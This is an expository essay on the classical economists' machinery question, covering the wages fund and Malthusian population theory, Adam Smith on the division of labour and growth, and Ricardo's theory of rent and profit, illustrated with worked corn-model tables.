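# Machinery and wages in classical economics, from Smith and Ricardo to Marx

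## Capital, wages and classes in classical economics

Classical economics is the tradition of economic thought that began with Adam Smith in 1776 and lasted, mainly in Britain, until about 1870. Classical economists asked what makes a country richer and how its yearly produce is divided among those with a claim on it. As machines spread through British industry, they argued for much of the nineteenth century over whether a labour-saving machine could lower wages or put people out of work permanently. Historians call this dispute the machinery question. They gave different answers, but nearly all reasoned from the same few ideas about capital, wages and population.

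Smith (1723–1790), a Scottish moral philosopher, set out most of those ideas in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), a clergyman, added a theory of population in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). David Ricardo (1772–1823) made a fortune on the stock exchange before publishing *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1817. He found writing painful, and Piero Sraffa, in his introduction to the *Principles*, describes how James Mill (1773–1836) coaxed and ordered him through writing the book. Ricardo added the chapter "On Machinery" to the third edition in 1821.

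Jean-Baptiste Say (1767–1832) spread Smith's doctrines in France, and John Ramsay McCulloch (1789–1864) spread Ricardo's in Britain with his *Principles of Political Economy* (1825). Nassau Senior (1790–1864) published his *Outline of the Science of Political Economy* in 1836, and James Mill's son John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) wrote the next generation's standard textbook, *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Karl Marx (1818–1883) adopted much of their framework in the first volume of *Capital* (1867) and used it to attack the system that the others had mostly defended.

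### Three classes and their incomes

In his preface, Ricardo divided the whole produce of the earth among the owners of land, who receive rent, the owners of capital, who receive profits, and the labourers, who receive wages. He thought the principal problem of political economy was to find the laws that govern this division. Smith had already described society as three "orders" living by rent, by wages and by profit. He knew that some people belong to more than one order, such as a weaver who earns both wages and profit because he can buy his own yarn and feed himself until he sells the cloth. But Smith estimated that everywhere in Europe twenty workmen served under a master for every one who was independent.

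Those twenty own no machines, so a machine affects them only through the demand for their labour and the prices they pay. They also cannot wait long for things to improve. Smith thought a master could usually live a year or two on what he had stored up, while few workmen could last a month without employment.

### Capital and produce

Classical economists treated capital as a stock of useful things more than a sum of money. Ricardo listed food, clothing, tools, raw materials and machinery, and sorted them by how long they last. Circulating capital perishes quickly, within the year in most of the examples, so its owner has to keep replacing it. Fixed capital, such as machines and buildings, lasts several years. A shoemaker who spends most of his capital on wages employs mainly circulating capital, while a brewer with durable buildings and equipment employs a good deal of fixed capital. The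 difference is one of degree, since Ricardo remarked that a steam engine outlasts a ship, a ship outlasts the labourer's clothes, and the clothes outlast his food.

Smith had defined fixed and circulating capital differently from Ricardo. In Book II of the *Wealth of Nations*, he called capital circulating if it earns a profit by changing hands and fixed if it does so while the owner keeps it. A farmer's seed corn was therefore fixed capital to Smith, although it is sown every year. Participants in the machinery debate used Ricardo's definition, under which circulating capital is mostly the food and other necessaries that employers advance to workers. Smith also made an important observation that holds under either definition. Every machine starts out as circulating capital, because somebody has to feed the workmen who build it.

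The year's gross produce is wages, profits and rent together, while net produce is profits and rent alone and so leaves out the wages that workers live on. Ricardo asked his readers to imagine five million workers who produce food and clothing for ten million people. The workers consume half, and the other half is the net produce. If seven million workers produced enough for twelve million, gross produce would rise by a fifth but net produce would be unchanged. In his view, the extra two million people would add nothing to the taxes or the army that the country could support, because moderate wages were a necessary expense of production and only profits and rent could be taxed. Similarly, a capitalist who makes £2,000 a year on a capital of £20,000 has no reason to care whether it employs a hundred men or a thousand. Ricardo even wrote that, if net income stayed the same, it did not matter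 whether a nation had ten or twelve million inhabitants.

### Wages as an advance, and the wages fund

The classical theory of wages is modelled on farming. Corn, which in British usage means grain and chiefly wheat, is harvested once a year. A labourer who ploughs in the autumn must wait until the following summer to help reap the crop, and Smith observed that he seldom has the means to keep himself until then. So the farmer feeds him from the last harvest and recovers the outlay, with a profit, from the next. Master manufacturers support their workmen in much the same way until the goods are ready.

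James Mill, in *Elements of Political Economy*, described wages as a kind of purchase, in which workers find it convenient to take their share of the product early and the capitalist who pays them owns the whole product. Later in the century, the American economist Francis Walker argued in *Walker on the Wage Fund* that English labourers had lost all power to save and so depended on employers for their entire subsistence, and that English economists had built a theory on these conditions.

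If employers pay wages out of a stock that already exists, the size of the stock limits what they can pay. This is the wages fund, and in symbols it is

w = F / N

where F is the stock set aside for wages, N is the number of workers and w is the average wage. Take a fund of 1,000 quarters of corn (a quarter is eight bushels) and 100 workers. The wage is 10 quarters a year. If farmers move 200 quarters into machine-building, 800 remain, which gives 8 quarters each.

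The fund for wages shrinks in the year after the machine is built. During the building year, the 200 quarters feed 20 builders, and every worker still receives 10. But the builders grow no corn. Suppose that each of the 80 men left on the land replaces the 10 quarters he ate and also produces a surplus, which the farmers consume as profit. The farmers then begin the next year with 800 quarters and a machine. They can employ all 100 workers at 8 quarters each, or keep paying 10 and employ only 80. Much of the disagreement between Ricardo and his critics was over whether the machine would later enlarge the harvest enough to rebuild the fund.

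The formula is always true as arithmetic, since any average is a total divided by a number. It explains wages only if F has a definite size before employers and workers agree on wages. Walker's *The Wages Question* quotes a strict statement of this kind, in which the fund is "a predetermined amount" and each worker's wage depends only on how many share it. John Stuart Mill withdrew his support for the doctrine in 1869.

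Earlier authors had hardly defended the wages-fund doctrine. Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, thought it nearly self-evident. F. W. Taussig, in *Wages and Capital* (1896), a history of the subject, found the essentials already in a popular book of dialogues that Jane Marcet published in 1816, a year before Ricardo's *Principles*. In Taussig's reading, James Mill and McCulloch used the ratio of capital to population chiefly to introduce the subject of population, which interested them more. Not everyone treated the fund as a fixed limit on wages. Robert Torrens, an economist of Ricardo's circle, assumed that wages come out of capital but still argued that a universal combination of workers might raise them, up to the point where lower profits discouraged saving. Smith's version was looser still, because he included the spare income that rich people spend on servants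 among the funds for wages.

### The natural wage and population

In the corn example N stayed at 100. Over a longer period it rises or falls, and the direction depends on what Ricardo called the natural price of labour, or natural wage. This is the wage at which workers can live and raise enough children to keep the population constant. It depends on custom as well as bare need. Ricardo wrote that an English labourer would think himself paid below the natural rate if he could afford only potatoes and a mud cabin, though people in some other countries brought up families on no more. The wage that workers actually receive is the market wage, which supply and demand determine from year to year.

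Malthus's theory of population explained why the market wage returns to its natural level. He held that population, unchecked, doubles every twenty-five years, as he believed it had done in the United States, while food can at best increase by the same fixed amount in each such period. If Britain began with seven million people and food for seven million, after a century it would have 112 million people and food for 35 million, so something must stop population growth long before then. Malthus thought that population ordinarily outgrows food little by little, until food for seven million must feed seven and a half or eight million. More labourers compete for the same work, so wages fall while food becomes dearer. People then put off marriage and have trouble rearing children, and population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more men and break up new land, food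 catches up, and the cycle can begin again. Malthus expected these swings to be irregular, disturbed by, among other things, inventions that save labour without a matching extension of the market for the product.

Modern economists put the mechanism into an equation. Davide Fiaschi and Rodolfo Signorino, in *The Ricardian System and the Industrial Revolution*, write it as

dP/dt = a · P · (w − wₙ)

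where P is the working population, wₙ is the natural wage and a is a positive number that sets the speed. Let the natural wage in the corn example be 8 quarters. At a market wage of 10, workers raise larger families, and if the fund stays at 1,000 quarters their number grows until 125 of them earn 8 each. The high wage has turned into more people.

Ricardo thought that if capital kept growing, the market wage could stay above the natural wage indefinitely, because each increase in the demand for labour could arrive before population had caught up with the last. He also hoped that workers would acquire a taste for comforts, which he considered the best security against overpopulation. Fiaschi and Signorino allow for something similar with a second equation, in which the natural wage gradually moves towards past market wages.

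In the reverse case, the natural wage is 10 quarters and machine-building has cut the fund to 800. The wage drops to 8, the population shrinks, and eventually 80 workers earn 10 quarters each again. The wage has returned to its original level, but the working population is a fifth smaller. The wage alone therefore cannot measure harm in this theory, which is why Ricardo wrote so much about employment and population in the chapter on machinery. He wrote of workers whose "privations have reduced their number", and Smith had described how the poor have many children but cannot keep them alive. Ricardo called a population "redundant" when it exceeds what the funds can employ. In his view, the power to support people and employ labour depended on gross produce, not net.

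### Wage, employment and labour share

This framework separates three questions that are easily confused. The first is about the real wage, meaning the goods that a wage will buy. The real wage can fall even when the money wage rises. In an example of Ricardo's, a labourer earns £24 when corn costs £4 a quarter and £25 when it costs £5, so his pay rises by a pound but buys five quarters of corn instead of six. The second question is how many people have work. The third is about the labour share, which is total wages divided by total income, or wN/Y. The figures below are invented, with wages and output in quarters of corn.

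| Case | Real wage | Workers employed | Total wages | Total output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 67% |
| Output outruns wages | 11 | 100 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 55% |
| A fifth of the jobs go | 10 | 80 | 800 | 1,200 | 67% |
| Bad harvest | 9 | 100 | 900 | 1,200 | 75% |

When wages rise more slowly than output, workers are better off even though the labour share falls. A fifth of jobs can disappear without changing either the wage or the labour share. A bad harvest can make workers poorer yet raise the labour share, because landlords and farmers lose proportionately more. Evidence about wages, employment or the labour share therefore does not settle a claim about either of the others, but writers on the machinery question have often answered each other as if it did.

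### The machines

Most of the machines that made the question urgent were for cotton. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, Richard Arkwright's water frame and Samuel Crompton's mule spread through British spinning from the 1770s, and each let one person tend many threads where a spinning wheel made one. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom for weaving in 1785, but the early models worked poorly, and manufacturers adopted power looms in large numbers only after 1810. The radical writer Thomas Hodgskin, in *Popular Political Economy* (1827), put the cotton industry at £30 million a year and noted that it had hardly been known sixty years before.

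Fiaschi and Signorino, following the economist John Hicks, describe the change in classical terms as a shift from manufactures that ran almost entirely on circulating capital to ones that tied up much of their capital in fixed form. The first machines were expensive because scarce skilled workers had to build them, and they became cheaper once machines could make other machines. Machine spinning came first, making yarn cheap and drawing thousands of people into hand weaving. By the time Ricardo wrote his chapter on machinery, the power loom had begun to compete with these weavers.

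## Adam Smith: division of labour, growth and high wages

Smith expected technical progress to make workers better off. The division of labour lets each worker produce more, and the growth of capital that funds it also raises the demand for labour. Machines contribute to both, but Smith hardly considered that they might put people out of work.

### The pin workshop

The *Wealth of Nations* opens with pin-making. In *Of the Division of Labor* (Econlib's text), Smith wrote that an untrained man could perhaps make one pin a day and certainly not twenty. In a workshop, one man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Smith had seen ten men share these tasks. They were poor and had only mediocre machinery, but on a good day they made about twelve pounds of pins. At more than 4,000 pins to the pound, that is 48,000 pins, or 4,800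 per man. Smith calculated that dividing the work had multiplied each man's output at least 240 times.

The comparison overstates the workshop's advantage, because Smith compared trained men working together with untrained men working alone. He also took the figure of eighteen from elsewhere. Edwin Cannan traced it to the French *Encyclopédie* of 1755 in his notes to the 1904 edition, which Econlib reprints.

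Smith attributed the gain from the division of labour to dexterity, saved time and machines. He used nail-making to illustrate dexterity. A blacksmith who has never made nails can make only two or three hundred bad ones a day, but Smith had seen boys under twenty, who had never followed any other trade, make more than 2,300. Specialists save the time that other workers lose in walking from one job to another and, Smith thought, in sauntering a little at the start of each. Machines let one man do the work of many. Smith considered this too obvious to need an example, but Cannan's notes give one from Smith's Glasgow lectures: two men and three horses do more in a day with a plough than twenty men do without it.

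### Inventors and markets

Smith credited common workmen with inventing many machines. He thought that people who spend all day on one simple operation naturally look for an easier way to do it. He told of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine, so that the valve worked by itself and he could go and play. Cannan considered the story largely mythical.

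Other improvements came from specialist machine-makers and from "philosophers", Smith's word for people whose trade is to observe and who can combine ideas from distant fields. Rosenberg (1965), in *Adam Smith on the Division of Labour*, found that Smith had ranked inventions by difficulty in his lectures and an early draft. A slave grinding corn might have thought of turning the upper millstone with a crank, a millwright probably devised the cogwheel, and only a philosopher could have conceived the steam engine.

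Specialisation pays only when there are enough customers. In Econlib's *That the Division of Labour is Limited*, Smith imagined a nailer in the remote Highlands who could make 1,000 nails a day, or 300,000 in a working year of 300 days, but could not sell even one day's output in a year. Cheap transport widens the market. In Smith's example, six or eight men with a ship could carry 200 tons of goods from London to Edinburgh and bring as much back in about six weeks. Moving the same load by road took fifty waggons, a hundred men and 400 horses.

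Farm work is harder to divide than manufacturing work because ploughing, sowing and reaping come in different seasons, and the same man often does all three. Smith suggested that this was why farming did not always improve as fast as manufacturing. Corn cost as little in Poland as in France, although France was much richer, so a country that learned to make cheap nails and cloth would not necessarily have cheap bread.

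### Why wages depend on growth

In Smith's theory, higher output per worker does not by itself raise wages. Before anyone owned land or capital, he reasoned, labourers kept everything they produced, so their wages would have risen with every improvement. That state ended long before the most important improvements were made. Once landlords take rent and masters take profit, a labourer earns what a master will agree to pay, which depends on how badly masters need workers.

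They need workers most when the funds for wages are growing. If this year's funds can employ more people than last year's, hands are scarce and masters bid against one another. If the funds have stayed the same for centuries, population has had time to catch up, and workers bid against one another instead. Wages are therefore highest in the countries that grow fastest, which need not be the richest. Smith's main examples were these:

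| Country | Funds for wages | Population | Common labourer's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Growing fast | Doubles in 20 to 25 years | 2s. sterling a day in New York |
| Great Britain | Growing | Takes 500 years or more to double | 1s. 6d. a day in London, 8d. in most of lowland Scotland |
| China | Stationary | Roughly constant | A little rice for a day's digging |
| Bengal | Shrinking | Falling through famine | Bare subsistence, or no work at all |

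Food was also cheaper in America than in England, so the gap in real wages was wider than the gap in money wages. Americans married young and had large families, yet employers still complained of a shortage of workers. Smith's description of China is less reliable because it relies on travellers' accounts that he admitted were inconsistent on many other points.

The population equation of Fiaschi and Signorino makes the reasoning exact. Suppose that the funds for wages grow at a constant rate g. The wage settles once population grows at the same rate, which requires a(w − wₙ) = g, or

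w = wₙ + g/a

Only the growth rate of the funds matters, not their size. In an invented example, the natural wage is 8 quarters of corn, and each quarter above it adds one percentage point to yearly population growth, so a is 0.01. A population that doubles in 25 years grows by about 2.8% a year, which requires a wage of 10.8 quarters. Doubling in 500 years requires only 8.1 quarters, and a stationary population requires 8. A single burst of progress therefore raises wages only temporarily. Smith called the progressive state cheerful, the stationary state dull and the declining state melancholy.

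Smith was confident that British wages stood above the minimum for raising a family. Employers paid less in winter than in summer, even though families needed more fuel then. In many places the money wage had not changed for half a century, while food prices changed every year, so families who managed when food was expensive must have been comfortable when it was cheap. Across much of lowland Scotland, the usual day wage had risen from five or six pence in the seventeenth century to eight pence by his time, while grain had become cheaper.

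Better methods had also lowered the price of what workers bought. Potatoes cost less than half as much as thirty or forty years earlier, and so did turnips, carrots and cabbages, which farmers now grew with the plough instead of the spade. Improvements in manufacturing had made coarse cloth and metal tools cheaper and better.

### Accumulation and falling profits

In *Of the Profits of Stock* (AdamSmithWorks' text), Smith argued that the growth of capital that raises wages also lowers the rate of profit. When many rich merchants put their capital into one trade, their competition reduces its profits, and he thought the same must happen in every trade if capital grows in all of them. He had no direct figures for profit, so he used interest rates, reasoning that people pay more to borrow money when they can make more with it. The legal maximum interest rate in England fell from 10% under Henry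 VIII to 5% under Queen Anne, while wages rose. In Bengal, where wages were miserable, farmers often paid 40% to 60%. New colonies were the exception, because plentiful good land kept both wages and profits high.

It is doubtful that Smith's reasoning about one trade applies to all trades. When capital crowds into one trade, that trade's product becomes cheaper relative to other goods, but goods cannot all become cheaper relative to one another. Smith was more convincing when he remarked that employers in a thriving town bid against one another for workmen, since higher wages leave less for profit. Ricardo later rejected Smith's explanation and traced falling profits to the rising cost of growing food.

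Smith did not expect lower profits to hurt workers. The demand for labour grows with capital whatever the rate of profit, and a large capital with small profits generally grows faster than a small capital with large ones. For example, a capital of £1,000 at 10% yields £100 a year, while £4,000 at 5% yields £200. But a falling rate of profit does not by itself imply a rising labour share. Total profit doubles in this example, so, leaving rent aside, labour's share rises only if total wages more than double.

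In *Technical progress, capital accumulation and income distribution in Classical economics*, Kurz (2010) analyses the classical theories using a wage frontier, the inverse relationship between wages and the rate of profit for given methods of production. Better methods shift the frontier, so that a given rise in wages reduces the rate of profit by less. Smith had something like this in mind at the end of his chapter on wages, where he argues that employers with more capital divide the work further and look for better machinery. Many goods then take so much less labour to make that they become cheaper even though each worker earns more.

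### What machines cost

Capital has to come before the division of labour. Smith pointed out in *Of the Division of Stock* that a weaver cannot give his whole time to weaving unless someone has stored enough food, materials and tools to last until he sells the cloth. As work becomes more finely divided, the same number of people need the same provisions but more materials and tools, so capital per worker has to rise.

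Smith had no doubt that machines repay this outlay. He wrote in *Of the Nature, Accumulation, and Employment of Stock* that their purpose is to enable the same number of labourers to do much more work. But the people who repair machines could have been producing food, clothing or lodging, so Smith subtracted the cost of upkeep from society's yearly produce to find what he called net revenue. Unlike Ricardo's net produce, net revenue includes wages. Cheaper machinery is therefore a gain to society. If the owner of a large manufactory cuts his yearly upkeep from £1,000 to £500, he will spend the other £500 on more materials and workmen.

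### Bargaining and repetitive work

High wages require masters to compete for workers, and Smith thought masters preferred not to compete. He described them as always and everywhere in a tacit combination to keep wages from rising. They could agree easily because they were few, and they could outlast their workmen in a dispute. Parliament had passed many acts against combining to raise wages and none against combining to lower them. Strikes generally achieved nothing and ended with the ringleaders punished or ruined.

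In Smith's account, masters could not hold wages for long below what workers needed to support a family, because the workforce would not then be replaced. Masters also lost bargaining power when capital grew so fast that they ran short of workers and outbid one another. Growth was therefore the workers' main protection in bargaining, and anything that reduced the demand for labour would have weakened that protection.

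Growth could not protect workers from the effects of the work itself. In *Education of Workers*, an extract from the last book of the *Wealth of Nations*, Smith argued that ordinary employment shapes most people's minds. A man who spends his life on one or two simple operations never has to solve a problem, and he usually ends up about as "stupid and ignorant" as a person can be. He cannot judge his country's interests or defend it in war, and he loses the ability to work vigorously at any other trade. Smith wanted the public to help pay for parish schools like those in Scotland, and he wanted these schools to teach geometry and mechanics instead of a little Latin. Marx later drew on this criticism and added an account of factory discipline.

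Smith describes workmen as inventive in the first book of *The Wealth of Nations* but as dulled in the last, a striking contrast that Marx and others noted. Rosenberg denied that Smith had contradicted himself. In his reading, a narrow task sharpens a worker's attention without improving his intelligence, and attention is enough for simple inventions, while machine-makers and philosophers supply the difficult ones. This reading fits Smith's texts well, and it implies that workmen will contribute less to invention as machinery becomes more complicated.

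### Did Smith overlook displacement?

Smith had some grounds for thinking the displacement of workers by machines a minor matter in 1776. He observed that the number of workmen in a trade generally increases along with the division of labour, and that the larger number makes finer division possible. Most employers also owned little machinery. A master tailor needed only a parcel of needles, and even a weaver, whose tools cost much more, put most of his capital into wages and materials. Ironworks and mines were the main exceptions. Where machines cost so little, employers could buy them without cutting far into the funds for wages. The rise in British wages supports this view, but only indirectly, because average wages can rise while particular trades lose workers.

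Several of Smith's examples nevertheless involve displacing workers. Six or eight sailors did work that would have taken a hundred men on the road. Smith had a reasonable answer in this case: road transport cost too much for most of the goods, so they would never have been sent that way. He offered no such answer for the labourers who had grown turnips with the spade. The boy with the string gained some time to play, but an employer who noticed the string would no longer have needed him.

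Smith also had reason to doubt that displaced workers would easily find other employment. Wages in a great town were often a fifth or a quarter higher than a few miles away, and Smith thought the gap persisted because a man is "of all sorts of luggage the most difficult to be transported". He also wrote, in the last book of *The Wealth of Nations*, that a lifetime at one simple task left a man unfit for other work.

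Smith can be partly excused because spinning machines had only begun to spread when he published The Wealth of Nations in 1776. He had changed little on these points by the fifth edition of 1789, the last in his lifetime, although machine-made yarn was by then creating work for hand weavers.

Smith did not consider what happens to workmen when an employer buys more machinery without new capital, and the date of his work does not explain this gap. He wrote in *Of the Nature, Accumulation, and Employment of Stock* that while an owner's whole capital stays the same, a smaller fixed part means a larger circulating part, which pays wages. He applied this only to savings on machinery, but it also means that an owner who puts £500 more into machines, with no new capital, has £500 less for materials and workmen. Smith did not address this case because he generally assumed that capital was growing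 when employers bought machines.

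## Ricardo on how technical progress divides income

Smith had argued that profits fall as a country grows because its capitalists compete with one another. Ricardo thought they fall because a growing population has to feed itself from poorer land, which makes food more expensive and forces employers to pay higher money wages. Better farming methods counteract this. In his theory, they benefit capitalists first and landlords only after the population has grown, while workers gain as long as the demand for labour exceeds the supply.

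### Rent and the worst land in use

Ricardo defined rent as what a farmer pays his landlord to use the soil's "original and indestructible powers". In ordinary speech, rent also includes what the farmer pays for drains, fences and barns, but Ricardo counted that part as profit on the capital invested in them. Rent in his sense exists because good land is scarce. In a new country with more fertile land than anyone needs, nobody will pay to use it. Once people have to farm poorer land as well, farmers compete for the better plots and will offer a landlord any excess over what they could earn on the worst land in use, which earns no rent.

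The same reasoning applies within a single farm. In Ricardo's example, £1,000 of capital yields 100 quarters of corn, a second £1,000 yields 85 and a third yields 75. If the tenant will invest the second £1,000 for 85 quarters, 85 must be enough to give him the ordinary profit, and the landlord can demand the extra 15 quarters from the first £1,000. When the tenant invests the third £1,000, the rent rises to 25 quarters on the first and 10 on the second.

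Economists call this differential rent and often attach Ricardo's name to it, though others discovered it too. Pasinetti's *Technical Progress* describes five essays that economists often cite as a simultaneous discovery of the theory. Torrens's and Ricardo's essays are both dated 24 February 1815. Only Torrens left out the case of successive outlays on the same land.

If Ricardo's theory of rent is right, rent does not raise the price of corn. The price has to cover the cost of growing the most expensive corn that people need, and farmers grow that corn on land, or with capital, that pays no rent. Ricardo thought that if landlords gave up their rents, the price of corn would stay the same and some farmers would live like gentlemen.

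### Three plots and a better harvest

The theory is easiest to follow when corn is the only product, the only wage and the only capital. Fiaschi and Signorino credit this corn model to the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who proposed it in the 1950s, and to Pasinetti, who put it into equations in 1960.

Suppose three plots each employ 100 workers, who receive 1 quarter of corn apiece in advance. The plots yield 150, 130 and 120 quarters. On the worst plot, the farmer lays out 100 quarters and gets back 120, so his rate of profit is 20%. Competition holds the other two farmers to the same profit of 20 quarters, and their landlords take 30 from the best plot and 10 from the middle one. Of the 400 quarters, workers receive 300, farmers 60 and landlords 40, so the labour share is 75%.

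Suppose a better crop rotation raises every yield by a tenth, to 165, 143 and 132 quarters. The worst plot now leaves 32 quarters after wages, so total profits rise to 96 and the rate of profit to 32%. Farmers receive 36 of the 40 additional quarters. Rent rises only to 44, because a 10% increase adds only slightly more corn on good land than on bad. Workers still receive 300 quarters, and each eats as much as before, but total output is now 440, so the labour share falls to about 68%.

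The labour share and the profit share are tied together here because wages are the only capital. If the capital is wN and the rate of profit is r, total profits are r · wN. Dividing by output Y gives

profit share = r · wN / Y = r × labour share

Before the improvement, 20% of 75% is 15%, and afterwards 32% of 68% is about 22%. Rent takes the remaining 10% in both cases.

Real farmers also own seed, ploughs and horses. Marx correctly objected in *Theories of Surplus Value* that when Ricardo divided the whole produce into wages, profits and rent, he forgot the part that has to replace capital other than wages. This omission affects the rule too. A farmer also expects a profit on his plough, so the profit share is larger than r times the labour share, which is one reason the rule fits British figures badly.

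The example also holds the wage constant, which is reasonable for one harvest but not for long. If the farmers add their extra 36 quarters to the next year's wages fund, 300 workers will share 336 quarters and earn 1.12 each. Ricardo expected something like this to follow an improvement. Higher profits would increase saving, which would raise wages, and higher wages would increase the population. Better farming therefore raises the rate of profit only to the extent that wages rise less than yields. If wages had also risen by a tenth, the rate of profit would have stayed at 20% and the labour share at 75%.

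### Why profits fall as population grows

At the original yields, a growing population requires a fourth plot, which yields 110 quarters to 100 workers, and later a fifth, which yields 100. The table compares these stages with and without the improvement. Each worker earns 1 quarter throughout.

| Stage | Output | Wages | Profits | Rent | Rate of profit | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
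| Three plots | 400 | 300 | 60 | 40 | 20% | 75% |
| Four plots | 510 | 400 | 40 | 70 | 10% | 78% |
| Five plots | 610 | 500 | 0 | 110 | 0% | 82% |
| Three plots, improved | 440 | 300 | 96 | 44 | 32% | 68% |
| Four plots, improved | 561 | 400 | 84 | 77 | 21% | 71% |
| Five plots, improved | 671 | 500 | 50 | 121 | 10% | 75% |

Without the improvement, the fourth plot cuts the rate of profit in half on every farm, even where the soil is as good as ever. Farmers on the better plots harvest the same corn but pay more of it to their landlords. Total profits fall too, although the farmers now use more capital. Ricardo expected this to happen eventually in a rich country. In his example, a capital of £1,000,000 yields £70,000 at 7%, but £1,100,000 yields only £66,000 at 6%.

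The labour share meanwhile rises from 75% to 82%, though no worker is better fed. It rises because each additional worker adds less corn than the one before but still needs enough to live on.

The improvement allows roughly one more plot to be farmed. Ricardo thought that people would stop accumulating capital well before profits reached zero, since nobody invests without some return for the trouble and risk. If farmers in the example stop when profits fall to 10%, the country ends up with four plots and 400 workers under the old methods, and five plots and 500 workers under the new ones. Each worker earns 1 quarter in either case, so the lasting effect of the improvement is more people and more rent. The wage would end up higher only if workers had by then come to regard a better standard of living as necessary.

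Ricardo compared the fall in profits to gravitation. He wrote that agricultural discoveries and better machinery for making necessaries check this fall "at repeated intervals". Imported corn has the same effect, because it lets a country avoid farming its worst land. He argued for free trade on these grounds in an 1815 essay on corn prices and profits. According to *Improvements in Agriculture in Ricardo's Essay on Profits* (1993), he left improvements out of the essay's basic model, though he agreed that they would make corn cheaper and raise the rate of profit. He doubted that in practice they would be what saved a country from the stationary state.

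### High wages and little corn

Ricardo's own figures are in money, and he admitted that he had chosen them at random to illustrate the principle. Ten men on a farm grow 180 quarters of wheat, which sells at £4 a quarter for £720. Each man earns £24 and spends half of it on three quarters of wheat and half on other things. That leaves the farmer £480, or 16% on a capital of £3,000. As the country turns to poorer land, the price of wheat rises, and the 180 quarters from this farm divide as follows:

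| Yield of the worst land | Price of a quarter | Rent | Profit | Wages | Money wages of ten men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 quarters | £4 | 0 | 120 | 60 | £240 |
| 160 quarters | £4 10s. | 20 | 103.4 | 56.6 | £255 |
| 140 quarters | £5 2s. 10d. | 40 | 86.7 | 53.3 | £274 5s. |

The price of wheat rises in exact proportion to the difficulty of growing it on the worst land. After paying rent, the farmer therefore always has £720 worth of wheat to cover wages and profit, whether that is 180 quarters or 140. As wheat becomes more expensive, he has to pay his workers more, and his profit falls from £480 to about £446. His rate of profit falls to just under 15%, or below 14% once the rising prices of his hay, grain and cattle have increased the value of his capital. A manufacturer's profit also falls, because his wage bill rises while his goods, which take no more labour to make, sell for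 the same price as before.

At the limit of Ricardo's example, wheat costs £20 a quarter. The worst land yields only 36 quarters, worth £720, all of which goes to the wages of the ten men who work it. The landlord of the best farm collects £2,880 in rent.

Ricardo described wages as rising throughout this process, although they bought less and less wheat. Each man in the example can still afford his three quarters of wheat and £12 of other goods, so he lives as he did before. Ricardo thought that in practice he would live worse, because bacon, shoes and linen would become more expensive along with wheat.

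He used the word in this way because he judged wages by the proportion of the produce that goes to workers or, equivalently, by the amount of labour needed to supply them. Money was an unreliable measure because gold can change in value. Quantities of goods did not explain profits, which depend on the share of the produce the employer has to give up. In *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo illustrated the point with an economy that makes hats, coats and corn. Of every hundred units produced, workers at first receive 25, landlords 25 and capitalists 50. Better methods then double the output of the same labour, and the division of every hundred changes to 22, 22 and 56. Workers now get 44 units instead of 25, or 76% more, but Ricardo said that their wages had fallen and profits had risen.

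Ricardo's statement that profits rise only when wages fall is compatible with workers growing much richer, provided that output grows even faster. A reader who misses this will take him to mean that employers prosper by making workers poorer.

Ricardo's proportion is close to the modern labour share, but in his account of profits he measured it after deducting rent. In the wheat example, wages rise from 33% to 38% of the £720 that remains after rent. If five farms yield 180, 170, 160, 150 and 140 quarters, and each employs ten men, the total harvest is 800 quarters and wages are worth about 267 quarters. Labour still receives a third of the total, as it did on the first farm alone. The labour share rose in the corn model because corn made up the entire wage. Here half the wage originally goes on goods whose price does not change, which is just enough to hold labour's share of the total steady.

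### Necessaries and luxuries

Profits depend on wages, and wages depend on the price of what workers buy, so an improvement's effect on profits depends a good deal on which goods it makes cheaper. The ten men spend £120 a year on things other than wheat. If new machinery lowers the cost of these by a quarter, the men can live as before on £210 instead of £240. If their wages then fall to £210, the farmer's profit rises from £480 to £510, or 17% on his capital, though nothing has changed on the farm.

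Wages need not fall quickly. Ricardo compared growth in which food takes more labour to produce with growth in which machinery makes food and clothing cheaper. In both, additional capital raises the demand for labour and the market wage. When food becomes more expensive, higher prices cancel most of the wage increase, and a small rise in population removes the rest. When food and clothing become cheaper, he expected the labourer's condition to be "very greatly improved" until the population had grown a great deal.

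A better way of making silk or velvet has no such effect on profits. The first manufacturers to adopt it earn more than usual until competitors move capital into the trade and the price falls. After that, the gain goes to buyers. Workers don't buy silk or velvet, so their wages and the general rate of profit stay the same. Ricardo considered the opposite case, in which luxuries become harder to produce, and concluded that general profits would not fall. By this reasoning, cheap cotton cloth raised profits only to the extent that workers wore it.

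In Pasinetti's version of the model, which Fiaschi and Signorino describe, workers and capitalists buy only necessaries, and landlords spend all their rent on luxuries. Conditions in the luxury trades therefore do not affect wages or the rate of profit, and only landlords benefit from improvements in those trades. Capitalists also bought silk, so the simplification misstates who benefits when silk becomes cheaper, but it does not change the result about profits.

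### Saving land and saving labour on the farm

In 1815 James Mill gave Ricardo what he called a "school exercise". According to *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, Ricardo was to prove, step by step, that agricultural improvements raise profits and have no other immediate effect. By the time he published the *Principles*, Ricardo had found that improvements can also lower rent, and that how they do so depends on whether they save land or labour.

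Manure and crop rotation save land, because they raise its yield. Ricardo imagined four equal portions of capital that produce 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters, or 340 in all, with a rent of 60. An improvement adds 25 quarters to each. If people still want only 340 quarters, farmers can withdraw the least productive portion and grow 345 with the other three, which yield 125, 115 and 105. Rent then falls from 60 to 30.

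Ricardo made the result look simpler than it is by adding the same amount to the yield of every portion of land. Manure is more likely to raise yields by the same percentage, which widens the gap between good and bad land. But his conclusion still holds. If every yield rises by 30%, the best three portions produce 351 quarters and the rent is 39, still well below the original 60.

Rent rose in the three-plot example because all three plots stayed in use. Even if the country had wanted only its original 400 quarters, it would have needed part of the worst plot, since the two best plots yield 308 after the improvement. Whether landlords lose from an improvement therefore depends on how much land it makes unnecessary, and on how soon a growing population needs that land again. Ricardo expected this growth to take a long time, with lower rents in the meantime.

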